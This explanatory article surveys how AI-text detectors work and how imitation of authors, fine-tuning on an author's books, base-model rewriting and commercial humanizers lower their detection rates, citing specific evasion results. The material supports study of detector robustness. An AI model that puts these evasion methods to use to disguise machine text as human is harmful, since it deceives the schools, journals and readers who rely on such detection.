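# How imitation of human writing and coding defeats AI-text detectors, and why detectors need continual updating

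## How detectors work and how their errors are measured

A detector of AI-generated text is a program that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a given piece of text or code. Most detectors return a score between 0 and 1, which a cut-off converts into a verdict. Detectors work because language models, by default, write differently from people in ways that software can measure. Those differences shrink when someone makes a model's output resemble human work, and they change when developers release new models. A detector's measured accuracy therefore applies only to a particular set of texts at a particular time.

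Schools run student essays through detectors, and employers who test programmers want to know whether candidates wrote the code they submitted. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, partnered with the detection company Pangram to screen submissions to its 2026 position paper track. The newsletter platform Substack lets readers scan posts with Pangram's detector. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) also lists Pangram deals with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, a manuscript-scanning service, and a content moderation company. In most of these places, a wrong flag amounts to an accusation against a real writer, which explains much of how developers build detectors and report their errors.

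### The traces that models leave

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train a base model, which only learns to continue text, on a huge collection of mostly human writing. They then train it further to answer requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

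This further training changes how models write. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an analysis of 66 linguistic features in which instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs, such as "implementation") 1.5 to 2 times as often. Base models came closer to the human texts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly reports that, in English, a base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style best overall.

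Instruction tuning also changes how predictable a model's text is. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models across 22 combinations of model family and dataset. In 18 to 20 of them, instruction tuning significantly widened the gap in predictability between human and model text. So a good part of what detectors pick up is probably chatbot style, which would be weaker in text from a base model.

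### Zero-shot detectors

A zero-shot detector uses no labelled examples of human and machine writing. It runs a text through a language model and measures how much probability the model gave to the words that actually occur. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

log PPL = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the model's probability for a token given everything before it. Perplexity itself is the exponential of this average.

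A model might assign the five words in "The meeting starts at noon" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, counting each word as one token. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −1.61, −3.00, −2.30, −0.69 and −2.30, which add up to −9.90. Dividing by five and dropping the minus sign gives a log-perplexity of 1.98, or a perplexity of about 7, the same as if each word had been picked from about seven equally likely options. If the last word were "dusk" instead, with a probability of 0.001, the log-perplexity would rise to 2.90 and the perplexity to about 18. People choose improbable words like "dusk" more often than models do, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

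Perplexity alone makes a weak detector, because it also depends on what the writer was asked to write about. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They had GPT-4 write a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The reply is unsurprising given the request, but the detector receives only the reply. Without the request, "capybara" next to "astrophysics" is improbable, so the detector gives the passage a high perplexity and labels it human-written.

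Their remedy, Binoculars, divides the log-perplexity by the cross-perplexity, which estimates how surprising any continuation of this particular text would be. It needs two closely related models, and the researchers used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon-7B. At each position in the text, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. The cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions are under the other's probabilities, weighting each candidate token by the first model's probability for it, and then averages over all positions.

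Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity of the two models on that text

If the log cross-perplexity of the example sentence is 2.5, the "noon" version scores 1.98 ÷ 2.5 = 0.79 and the "dusk" version scores 2.90 ÷ 2.5 = 1.16. The denominator is the same because both models predict the last word from the same four words in each version. Hans and colleagues classify text as machine-written if it scores below 0.901, so "noon" would count as machine and "dusk" as human, though five words are far too few for a real verdict. The capybara passage has a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. But its cross-perplexity is also high, so the ratio is 0.73 and Binoculars correctly classifies the passage as machine text.

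In those early-2024 tests, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's output while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text. But methods based on probabilities are known to misjudge some kinds of human writing. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that perplexity-based detectors wrongly flag human documents in language models' training data, such as the Declaration of Independence, because the model has practically memorised the text and can predict every word. Plain vocabulary can also cause false positives. Hans and colleagues cite an earlier test in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of English exam essays by non-native speakers.

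### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns to distinguish human from machine text using labelled examples. Most of the well-known commercial products now work this way. GPTZero began by measuring perplexity and its variation across a text, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes its current version as a neural classifier trained on large collections of human and machine text. Pangram's technical report describes the training procedure in the most detail, but the company's founders wrote it, so its accuracy figures are the vendor's own.

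Developers start with human text old enough that very little machine text could be mislabeled as human. Emi and Spero gathered about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The collection included 15 million business and product reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing. They kept 4 million documents out of training to measure false positives later.

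Developers then have a language model write a "mirror" of each human document in the training set, on the same topic and of about the same length. For an essay, the model might first propose a title for the human original and then write an essay under that title. Sometimes it also gets the original's opening sentences to continue from, which brings its style closer to the original and makes the pair harder to tell apart. Without this pairing, a classifier would learn shortcuts. For example, chatbots tend to give longer answers than people do, and a classifier that has only learned to measure length fails when someone asks for a short answer. Developers remove chatty openings from the model's text for the same reason.

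The developers then fine-tune a classifier. They take a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language, add a final layer with two outputs, human and machine, and adjust the network's weights until its outputs fit the labels. This step takes little computing power. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained small detectors of this type in about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

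Adding more random training examples soon stops improving a detector. In Emi and Spero's experiments, accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per type of text, and even a million examples in total did not raise it above 98%. They attribute this to most pairs being so easy that the network quickly gets them right and has nothing more to learn from them. It needs hard cases near the boundary between the two classes.

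To find those cases, they ran the half-finished detector over the large pool of human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged, up to 10,000 per type of text. They generated a mirror for each, added both to the training set, retrained, and repeated this until the detector stopped improving. This method, called hard negative mining, cut the share of human text wrongly flagged from 2.29% to 0.02% on documents held out from training. The share fell from 5.34% to 0.05% for Wikipedia articles and from 6.60% to zero for emails. Emails were in neither round of training, which suggests that the network had learned something more general than a list of exceptions.

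The last step is to set the threshold. Developers score human texts not used in training and place the cut-off so that only an acceptable share scores above it. With 10,000 human texts and a tolerance of 1%, the cut-off goes just below the hundredth-highest score. Some products use several cut-offs. In *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), a score up to 0.25 means human, one of 0.75 or more means AI, and the range between means light or moderate AI assistance. Because a threshold set this way depends only on human text, it limits false accusations, at least for writing like the texts used to set it, but doesn't guarantee how much machine text will score above it.

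### False positives, detection and AUROC

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human work that it flags as machine-made. The detection rate is the share of machine-made work that it flags, and the share it doesn't flag is the miss rate. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the detection rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other. The table shows this tradeoff for an invented detector, with 100 human and 100 machine texts sorted by score.

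| Score | Human texts | Machine texts | False positive rate if the threshold is the bottom of this band | Detection rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1 | 20 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 | 40 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 30 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 20% | 98% |
| 0 to 0.4 | 80 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.6, the detector catches 90 of the 100 machine texts and wrongly flags the work of 10 people. A school that can accept only one false accusation in a hundred must raise the threshold to 0.9, at which the detector misses 80 of the machine texts.

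Researchers often summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If ties within a band count as half, the invented detector has an AUROC of 0.94, which looks good, but it detects 20% of machine texts at the threshold the school needs.

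The gap arises because AUROC counts all pairs equally. The table holds 10,000 pairs of one human and one machine text. The single human text in the top band outranks 80 machine texts, but those 80 pairs are less than 1% of the total, so they barely lower the AUROC. Yet that one text forces the threshold up. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC often had no correlation with the detection rate when they held false positives below 1%, and they argue for reporting the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

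Real detectors also catch less machine text when fewer false positives are allowed, though the drop is usually smaller. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports results for a detector built on token probabilities. With one scoring model, it caught 97.7% of machine text at a 10% false positive rate, 95.3% at 5% and 83.3% at 1%. With a different scoring model, detection fell only from 98.7% to 96.3% over the same range.

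Even a small false positive rate matters because most of the writers checked may well be honest. Among 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a 1% rate produces 100 false accusations, while a 0.01% rate produces one.

### Accuracy on unaltered machine text

Vendors claim accuracy of 99.98% for Pangram 3.0 and 99.39% for GPTZero, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Results from outside tests come fairly close to these figures for text that nobody has altered to escape detection.

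The most detailed of these tests is Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), from the University of Chicago. The two economists collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in content and length. The economists then scored all the passages with three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one based on the neural network RoBERTa.

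The economists Jabarian and Imas reported errors in two ways. One used the same fixed threshold for every detector. The other used a separate threshold for each detector and genre, chosen to maximize the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate. They explain in a later version of the paper that vendors do not disclose their own thresholds. Fitting the thresholds showed each detector at its best, but it also somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the thresholds were fitted on the same passages used for the test.

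| Detector | Human text flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Machine text missed at 0.5 (range over the four models) | Human text flagged, fitted thresholds (worst genre) | Machine text missed, fitted thresholds (worst genre and model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 77.8% | 51.0% |

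The commercial detectors did worst on short reviews and better on longer texts. Novel excerpts make up half of the corpus and average nearly a thousand words, so the pooled figures at a threshold of 0.5 are weighted toward a genre that is easier to classify. The RoBERTa detector was trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and by 2025 it was flagging nearly all human writing as AI-generated at the fixed threshold.

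Originality.ai's row shows that a detector can rank texts very well and still miss much of the machine text if the threshold is poorly chosen. On text from Claude Opus 4, its AUROC was above 0.98 in every genre, yet it missed 30% of that text at a threshold of 0.1 and 42% at 0.9. The fitted threshold for novels was 0.0032, so many machine-written novel excerpts evidently scored very low but still higher than nearly all the human excerpts.

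GPTZero objects that the economists read the wrong field of its programming interface. When the company reran the same benchmark, GPTZero reached 99.5% accuracy, against 99.1% for Pangram and 85% for Originality.ai. The objection is somewhat plausible because GPTZero's error rates in the study barely change between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, as would be expected if the field held little more than a yes or a no. The order of the top two products is therefore less certain than it appears in the table. The products differed much more when Jabarian and Imas tested them on text from a humanizer, a tool that rewrites machine text so that detectors take it for human.

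Tests from 2026 agree that detectors make few errors on unaltered text. The research group Epoch AI found that the same three commercial products missed at most 1% of passages that newer models wrote from a basic prompt. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts or on recent models' output. In larger samples of human writing, Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 scientific abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover* and 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

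These low rates count only confident "AI" verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirms them for GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Also counting GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident verdicts raised its false positive rate per essay about tenfold.

Since the autumn of 2026, asking a leading general-purpose chatbot who wrote a text has been a serious alternative to using a specialised detector. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on some 36,000 documents from 24 datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram. The chatbots' ability is new. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024,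 scored 55% at telling who wrote the prose, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%.

### Distribution shift

All these results depend on how closely the texts a detector judges match the texts it was trained on. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, fine-tuned five networks on two collections of questions and answers. Each network had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on new texts from the collection it had trained on, but did worse on the other collection, which covered different topics and had machine answers from a different model.

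Ren and colleagues explain why near-perfect training results offer little protection against later errors. Many boundaries can perfectly separate the human texts in a training set from the machine texts. Training produces one of them, but the data doesn't determine where it should run in regions with no training texts. If later machine text falls in such a region, the detector may classify it as human, even though another boundary that fit the training data equally well would have caught it.

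They name three sources of shift, including imitation and new models. In imitation, someone has a model write more like a person, or rewrites its output until a detector classifies it as human. In their experiments, rewriting machine text for this purpose lowered Pangram's detection rate from 96.0% to 27.0%. New models cause shift even when no one is trying to evade detection. Shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram labelled only 34% of that model's outputs as AI-written or AI-assisted, while it was close to perfect on older models.

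Human writing changes as well. A statistical method trained on scientific abstracts from 2010 estimated that language models had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true figure was presumably close to zero. This drift may be the hardest to correct. Developers can always generate more text from a new model, but human text from before 2022 is becoming outdated, and they have to verify that a person wrote anything more recent.

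## Machine text that imitates human authors

In style imitation, a model writes in the manner of particular human samples, whereas in most of the tests described so far the researcher specified only the subject. The model can read the samples in its prompt, or someone can train it further on them. Commercial detectors still catch most imitations when the model has only read a few samples, but they caught almost none of the output when Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, trained each model on the complete works of a single author.

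### The default style of a chatbot

A chatbot given no style instructions tends to write in the same voice whatever the subject. *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026), a post on Pangram's own blog, therefore describes detection as a form of author identification. According to the post, training assistant models to write clear and helpful answers gives them preferences that are very hard to suppress later. Pangram's classifier learns something like a map on which texts in similar styles lie close together. Human and machine texts form separate clusters, and the classifier judges a new text by its position on the map.

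Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026), in *Seeing in Pangram Space*, looked for this map inside Pangram 3.3.2. They ran documents held out from training through the network, recorded the numbers each layer computed, and tested whether a simple linear classifier could identify a document's origin from them. After the second layer, the classifier could tell human from machine text with 83% accuracy. By layer 24 it made no mistakes, though the test set held only 100 documents. A similar classifier could tell which of six model families, such as Claude or ChatGPT, had produced a text, with up to 91% accuracy. Pangram's developers had given the network no labels for model family, so it had learned these differences as a by-product. Pangram 3.2 separated the families less cleanly but still beat version 3.1 at telling human from machine text, so a detector doesn't seem to need this ability.

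Other chatbots can recognise these house styles too. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could tell almost perfectly which of the three biggest labs had made the model that wrote a text. Some of the differences are simply in vocabulary. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes a comparison of texts about diabetes in which ChatGPT tended to use "glucose" and Gemini "blood sugar".

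The particular habits change from one model to the next. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a marketing firm's study, counted stylistic habits in three current models. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers. But it used negative descriptions, which say what something is not, 12 times as often as people do, and Claude made "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often. Checking a text against a list of familiar giveaways would therefore work badly now, though a classifier trained on recent output would still have many signals to use. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) also reports that the frontier models it studied overused rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and inanimate subjects.

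Asking a model for a different style changes its writing less than one might expect. Carnegie Mellon University, which helped produce the analysis of 66 linguistic features mentioned earlier, explains in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* that the dense, noun-heavy style of instruction-tuned models limits their ability to mimic other styles. An essay on Pangram's website argues that a model asked for a style produces a caricature, reproducing the style's best-known features but smoothing out irregularities such as a sudden fragment or an uncharacteristic verb.

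Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, instructed an agent running on Claude Opus 5 to avoid the stylistic giveaways of AI prose. Pangram 4 scored its stories as entirely AI-written with or without the instruction. Across four kinds of task, the average share of text that Pangram scored as AI rose from 77% to 82% with the instruction.

Samples of a person's writing give a model more information about their style than a description does. If the prompt includes several pages by one author, the model is more likely to reproduce that author's habits. The preferences from instruction tuning remain in the model's weights, so the output mixes them with the author's habits.

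The samples also cause a version of the capybara problem, because a zero-shot detector receives only the new text. Suppose a novelist often starts sentences with "And", a word to which a chatbot would normally give a probability of 1% in that position. Given the novelist's passages, the chatbot might raise this to 15%, which corresponds to a negative log-probability of 1.9. If the detector still gives the word a probability of 1%, it records a value of 4.6, and larger values make it more likely to classify the text as human.

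Trained detectors have a different weakness. Few of the machine-written mirrors in their training data are likely to copy one writer's habits in detail, so a detector may have seen little machine text that resembles a close imitation.

### Epoch AI's test with five samples per author

Epoch AI measured how much imitation affects detection, using the detector versions available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 pre-2022 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. A coding agent found the passages and checked each one against an archived copy of the source.

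Epoch used three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every author, each model read five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose. Epoch then reduced the subject to a plain request of a few words, such as one for a short story about a lost dog, and gave that request to the same model without any samples. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain texts. Each imitation was paired with a plain text from the same model on the same topic, so neither the topic nor the choice of model can explain a difference in detection. Epoch also removed titles and headings, which might have revealed the format.

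The researchers ran everything through Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai at their default settings. They counted a machine text as detected only if the verdict was a clear "AI".

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain machine text missed | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| **Imitations missed, all** | **10%** | **11%** | **18%** |
| Scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |
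| Blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 14% | 14% |

On average, a detector missed 38 of the 297 imitations, or 13%, according to a calculation in The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Ronacher's *Interpreting Pangram* (2026) reports that Pangram claims to miss 0.34% of AI text. That figure is for the newer version 4, so it doesn't contradict Epoch's result. But it is an average over some mixture of texts, so a school or journal worried about imitation can't assume it applies to them.

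Scientific writing accounted for 25 of Pangram's 30 misses, and Gemini wrote 16 of those 25 texts. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific texts but only about 5% of all the other imitations. Because the sample included just 33 scientific texts by Gemini, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds.

Scientific prose may be easier to imitate undetected because it already resembles a chatbot's default style. It is dense and full of nouns, and its conventions leave authors fewer choices. A model therefore has to change its style less than when it imitates a novelist, whose voice depends more on the irregularities that models tend to smooth out. Plain scientific text must still carry some chatbot signature, because the three detectors together made only one error in 297 verdicts on it. My guess would be wrong if that signature were strong, but a few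 samples were often enough to remove it.

No model was the best imitator against every detector. Pangram missed Gemini's texts most often, while Originality.ai missed GPT-5.5's. GPTZero's current version is a trained classifier like the other two, although Epoch describes it as relying on perplexity. The weakness all three share is therefore less surprising than The Decoder suggests when it stresses that their methods differ.

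Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "Mixed" verdict, meaning that a text is part human and part AI. Epoch counted this as a miss, since a model had written every imitation in full. Counting it as a detection lowers Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. An editor who sees "Mixed" will probably take a second look, so the lower figures may be closer to what happens in practice. The change would have added no false positives in this test, because neither product called any human passage mixed, but the admissions essays mentioned earlier show that it sometimes can.

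Epoch tested a single kind of imitation, with five samples and passages of one length. It didn't test manual editing or the humanizers covered in a later section. The 90% confidence intervals for the overall miss rates run from roughly 8% to 22%. The imitated writers were also well known, so their work was probably in the models' training data, which may have made them easier to imitate than an unknown student.

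Because Epoch recorded only the detectors' default verdicts, its results don't show whether a lower threshold would have caught more imitations. There may be some room to lower it, since Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. That result is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more because each author supplied five passages.

### Models trained on one author's books

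Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether AI could compete with professional writers at literary prose, in a preregistered experiment that included detection as one part. They chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate them in excerpts of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's voice and a detailed account of what the new excerpt should contain.

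GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and samples, and produced 150 excerpts in total. At a threshold of 0.9, Pangram flagged 97% of these and GPTZero flagged 91%. Neither flagged any of the human writers' excerpts. Pangram's miss rate was close to the 1% Epoch found for fiction, even though Epoch's newer models saw only five samples. For literary prose, at least, there is no sign that showing a model more samples does much to hide its authorship.

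For 30 living authors, the researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works, excluding the original passages on which the writing tasks were based. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt. Pangram flagged 3% of these excerpts and GPTZero flagged none.

The 3% rate means that Pangram caught one of only 30 excerpts, and a sample that small is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 17%. The comparison is also imperfect because the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the trained models were all versions of GPT-4o. But neither problem plausibly explains a fall from 97% to 3%. The models weren't reproducing the books, either. The excerpts scored only 0.16 to 0.23 against the authors' original texts on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1.

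Training the AI on an author's books improved its writing, whereas some other ways of fooling a detector damage the text. In blind comparisons, readers with creative writing training judged which of two excerpts was closer to the author's style. When the AI had only been given samples, the odds that they chose its excerpt were 0.16 times the odds that they chose the human one. Training on the author's books raised this ratio to 8.16, and raised the ratio for overall quality from 0.13 to 1.87.

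The researchers also asked why these expert readers disliked the prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as most AI-like. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the readers' choices, but after training it accounted for only 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that training reduces the artificial features of the prose instead of just masking them. But clichés and two other stylistic measures together explained only about a quarter of the original link, so most of the features that both put readers off and raised Pangram's score are still unidentified.

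Training a model and generating text cost a median of $81 per author, so expense is not much of a barrier. A bigger barrier is the need for a large body of one person's writing, which a novelist's publisher has but most students don't.

### Base models and the traces of instruction tuning

Further training changes a model's weights, while giving it writing samples does not. One explanation for the large difference in detection is that training on human prose undoes some of the effects of instruction tuning. The best evidence for this comes from *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

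The researchers took 256 human passages and 256 AI-written ones from two public collections, including news, books, Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts. They cut each passage down to its first sentence, had a model continue it, and gave the detectors only the continuation. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, so that each comparison was between models with the same pretraining.

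| Continuations of human-written openings | Human probability, GPTZero | Human probability, Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

These figures are the average probability of human authorship that each detector assigned, not the share of texts that passed as human. The gaps were similar for Qwen3-8B and for openings taken from AI text. Continuations of human openings scored slightly more human than continuations of AI openings, which fits the idea that a model adopts some of the style of the text it continues. But this effect was small compared with the difference between base and instruction-tuned models.

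Xu and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned models further on ordinary educational web pages, without reference to any detector. This restored much of the human score that instruction tuning had removed. The comparison is a useful control because the models' size and pretraining stayed the same throughout. It could also explain the results with single authors, since training GPT-4o on novels is also further training on human prose.

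Further training doesn't always have this effect. When Xu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's fine-tuning service to rewrite AI text as human text, both detectors still gave its output low human scores. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own instruction tuning during the process, but couldn't check. That can't fully explain the result, because Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI too and got the opposite result. The experiments also differed in the model, the task and the version of Pangram.

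Xu and colleagues infer from their results that current detectors respond mainly to the effects of instruction tuning and to the surrounding context, and much less to anything common to all machine text. This seems right for the detectors they tested, but it doesn't follow that base-model text has no detectable traces. Developers train detectors largely on chatbot output, so base-model text may fall in one of the regions where, as Ren and colleagues pointed out, the training data doesn't determine the boundary. Xu and colleagues leave open whether detectors could learn to recognise base-model text reliably.

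Dhingra and Pruthi repeated part of the experiment on Pangram 4, using 30 continuations of about 250 words from each of six base models in four families. Pangram labelled between 1 and 11 of each model's 30 continuations as AI. It detected the larger models less often, presumably because they match human writing more closely. It detected Qwen3-8B most often, and the researchers suspect that this model's pretraining data included a lot of synthetic text of the kind used in instruction tuning. If so, base models are becoming more like instruction-tuned ones, and some newer base models may be easier to detect than older ones.

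Detection also depends on the kind of text. When Dhingra and Pruthi gave a base model two worked examples and had it perform whole tasks on its own, Pangram classified only 11% of its fiction as AI but 85% of its answers to health questions. Physicians wrote the examples for the health questions, so the model wasn't just copying a chatbot's style from them. A base model can evidently produce text that a detector recognises, at least in a format that chatbots use very often.

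According to Dhingra and Pruthi, Pangram acknowledges that base-model text is outside the scope of its detector. They cite an August 2026 post in which Pangram co-founder Bradley Emi explains that detection relies on statistical signatures left by instruction tuning. This limit is defensible for a commercial product because students and authors mostly use chatbots, and a base model is a poor substitute. In the same tests, an AI judge rated only 7% of the base model's stories coherent, compared with 100% for the agent running on Claude Opus 5.

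The limit is harder to defend once people combine a base model's style with a chatbot's competence. Xu and colleagues used their finding to build a rewriting method that made AI text score as more human on both GPTZero and Pangram, though the text lost some of its meaning. A later method by Dhingra and Pruthi lowered Pangram 4's average AI score from 77% to 24% while mostly preserving the quality of the answers, but it cost up to 30 times as much per answer.

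Dhingra and Pruthi urge detection companies to add base-model output to their training data. That would probably catch some of this text, but it could also raise the false positive rate. Base models are trained to match human writing, so a detector that flags more of their output is likely to flag more human writing too.

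## Humanizer tools that rewrite machine text

Humanizers rewrite finished machine text, so their users don't need samples of an author's prose or a specially trained model. Detection rates vary widely between tests. The detector Pangram missed at most 5% of humanized text in any genre in a 2025 test, but more than 96% in a 2026 test that used a different humanizer.

Rewriting became a well-known attack on detectors in 2023, when Krishna, Song and colleagues showed in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* that simple paraphrases got past the detectors of the time. They released their paraphrasing model openly so that others could test detectors against it. As a defence, they proposed recording what a language model writes and checking suspect texts against that record.

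*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) credits that result with setting off a wave of commercial humanizers. Companies sell these tools mainly to students, but also to marketers who don't want search engines to recognise hundreds of blog posts as machine-written. At the time of the survey, two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's store for custom chatbots were humanizers.

### What humanizers change

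Masrour and colleagues, who work at Pangram, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools by reading several samples of each tool's output. The simplest tools keep each sentence's structure and replace individual words with synonyms that often don't fit. Pangram (2025) cites "bosom peril" for "breast cancer" and a student essay about "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." Some tools also delete spaces between sentences or insert unusual characters. These changes alter how a detector splits the text into tokens, so the sequences familiar to the detector disappear, though a reader may not notice.

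Other humanizers are language models instructed to write like a person or further trained to paraphrase. They may reword several sentences together, drop some and add others. Masrour and colleagues found that these tools strayed further from the source than the tools that swap synonyms. The better ones matched the source's tone and level, but many others turned everything into formal academic prose or schoolchild's English. The worst added invented citations, strings of question marks and fragments that made no sense.

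The researchers sorted the tools by fluency and faithfulness, without considering how well they evaded detection. They put eight tools in the top tier, four in the middle and seven in the bottom. To check the tiers, they asked GPT-4o whether the original or humanized version of a passage was more fluent and coherent. If humanizing had no effect, GPT-4o should have picked the humanized version about half the time. It did so 26.0% of the time for the top tier, 14.7% for the middle and 2.7% for the bottom, with 25 samples per tool. Even the top-tier tools therefore usually made the text less fluent and coherent, at least as judged by GPT-4o.

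The survey's detection tests used student essays and focused on the top tier. The table includes a Pangram model trained on no humanized text.

| Detector | Machine text caught, 5% false positives | Humanized text caught, 5% false positives | Humanized text caught, default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% | 34.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% |
| Pangram model without humanized training data | 100% | 95.7% | 73.1% |

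The Pangram model's two results for humanized text differ because of the threshold. At its default setting, the model flagged only 0.27% of human essays. Humanizing moved many machine texts just below that strict cut-off, but most still scored higher than 95% of human essays. Humanizers therefore do some of their damage by lowering the model's confidence, while leaving the ranking of the texts mostly intact. Masrour and colleagues recovered much of the loss by retraining on humanized text, though this had a drawback that a later section covers.

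Rewriting also removes watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's word choices to make its output recognisable. Masrour and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with Google's SynthID watermark and ran them through Krishna and colleagues' paraphraser. At a 1% false positive rate, detection of the watermark fell from 66.5% to 1.5%.

### Why a plain rewrite can fail

A chatbot that rewords a text chooses words much as it does when writing from scratch, so the new version has the style of the model that rewrote it. A detector that has learned chatbot style in general may recognise the new version as easily as the original, or more easily.

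Baidya and colleagues tested this on five networks they had trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers. They had a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrite 200 machine answers from each of their two collections in two stages. The light rewrite varied sentence length and made the tone less formal. The heavy rewrite started from the light one, removed more of the patterns typical of chatbots, and allowed small grammatical slips. They compared each version with the same 200 human texts from its collection.

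In Baidya and colleagues' table, light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of the ten combinations of network and collection. The exception was DistilBERT, the smallest of the five networks, whose AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951 on the collection it had trained on, although the paper says there were no exceptions. Baidya and colleagues attribute the general increase to the rewriting model adding its own traces to those already in the text.

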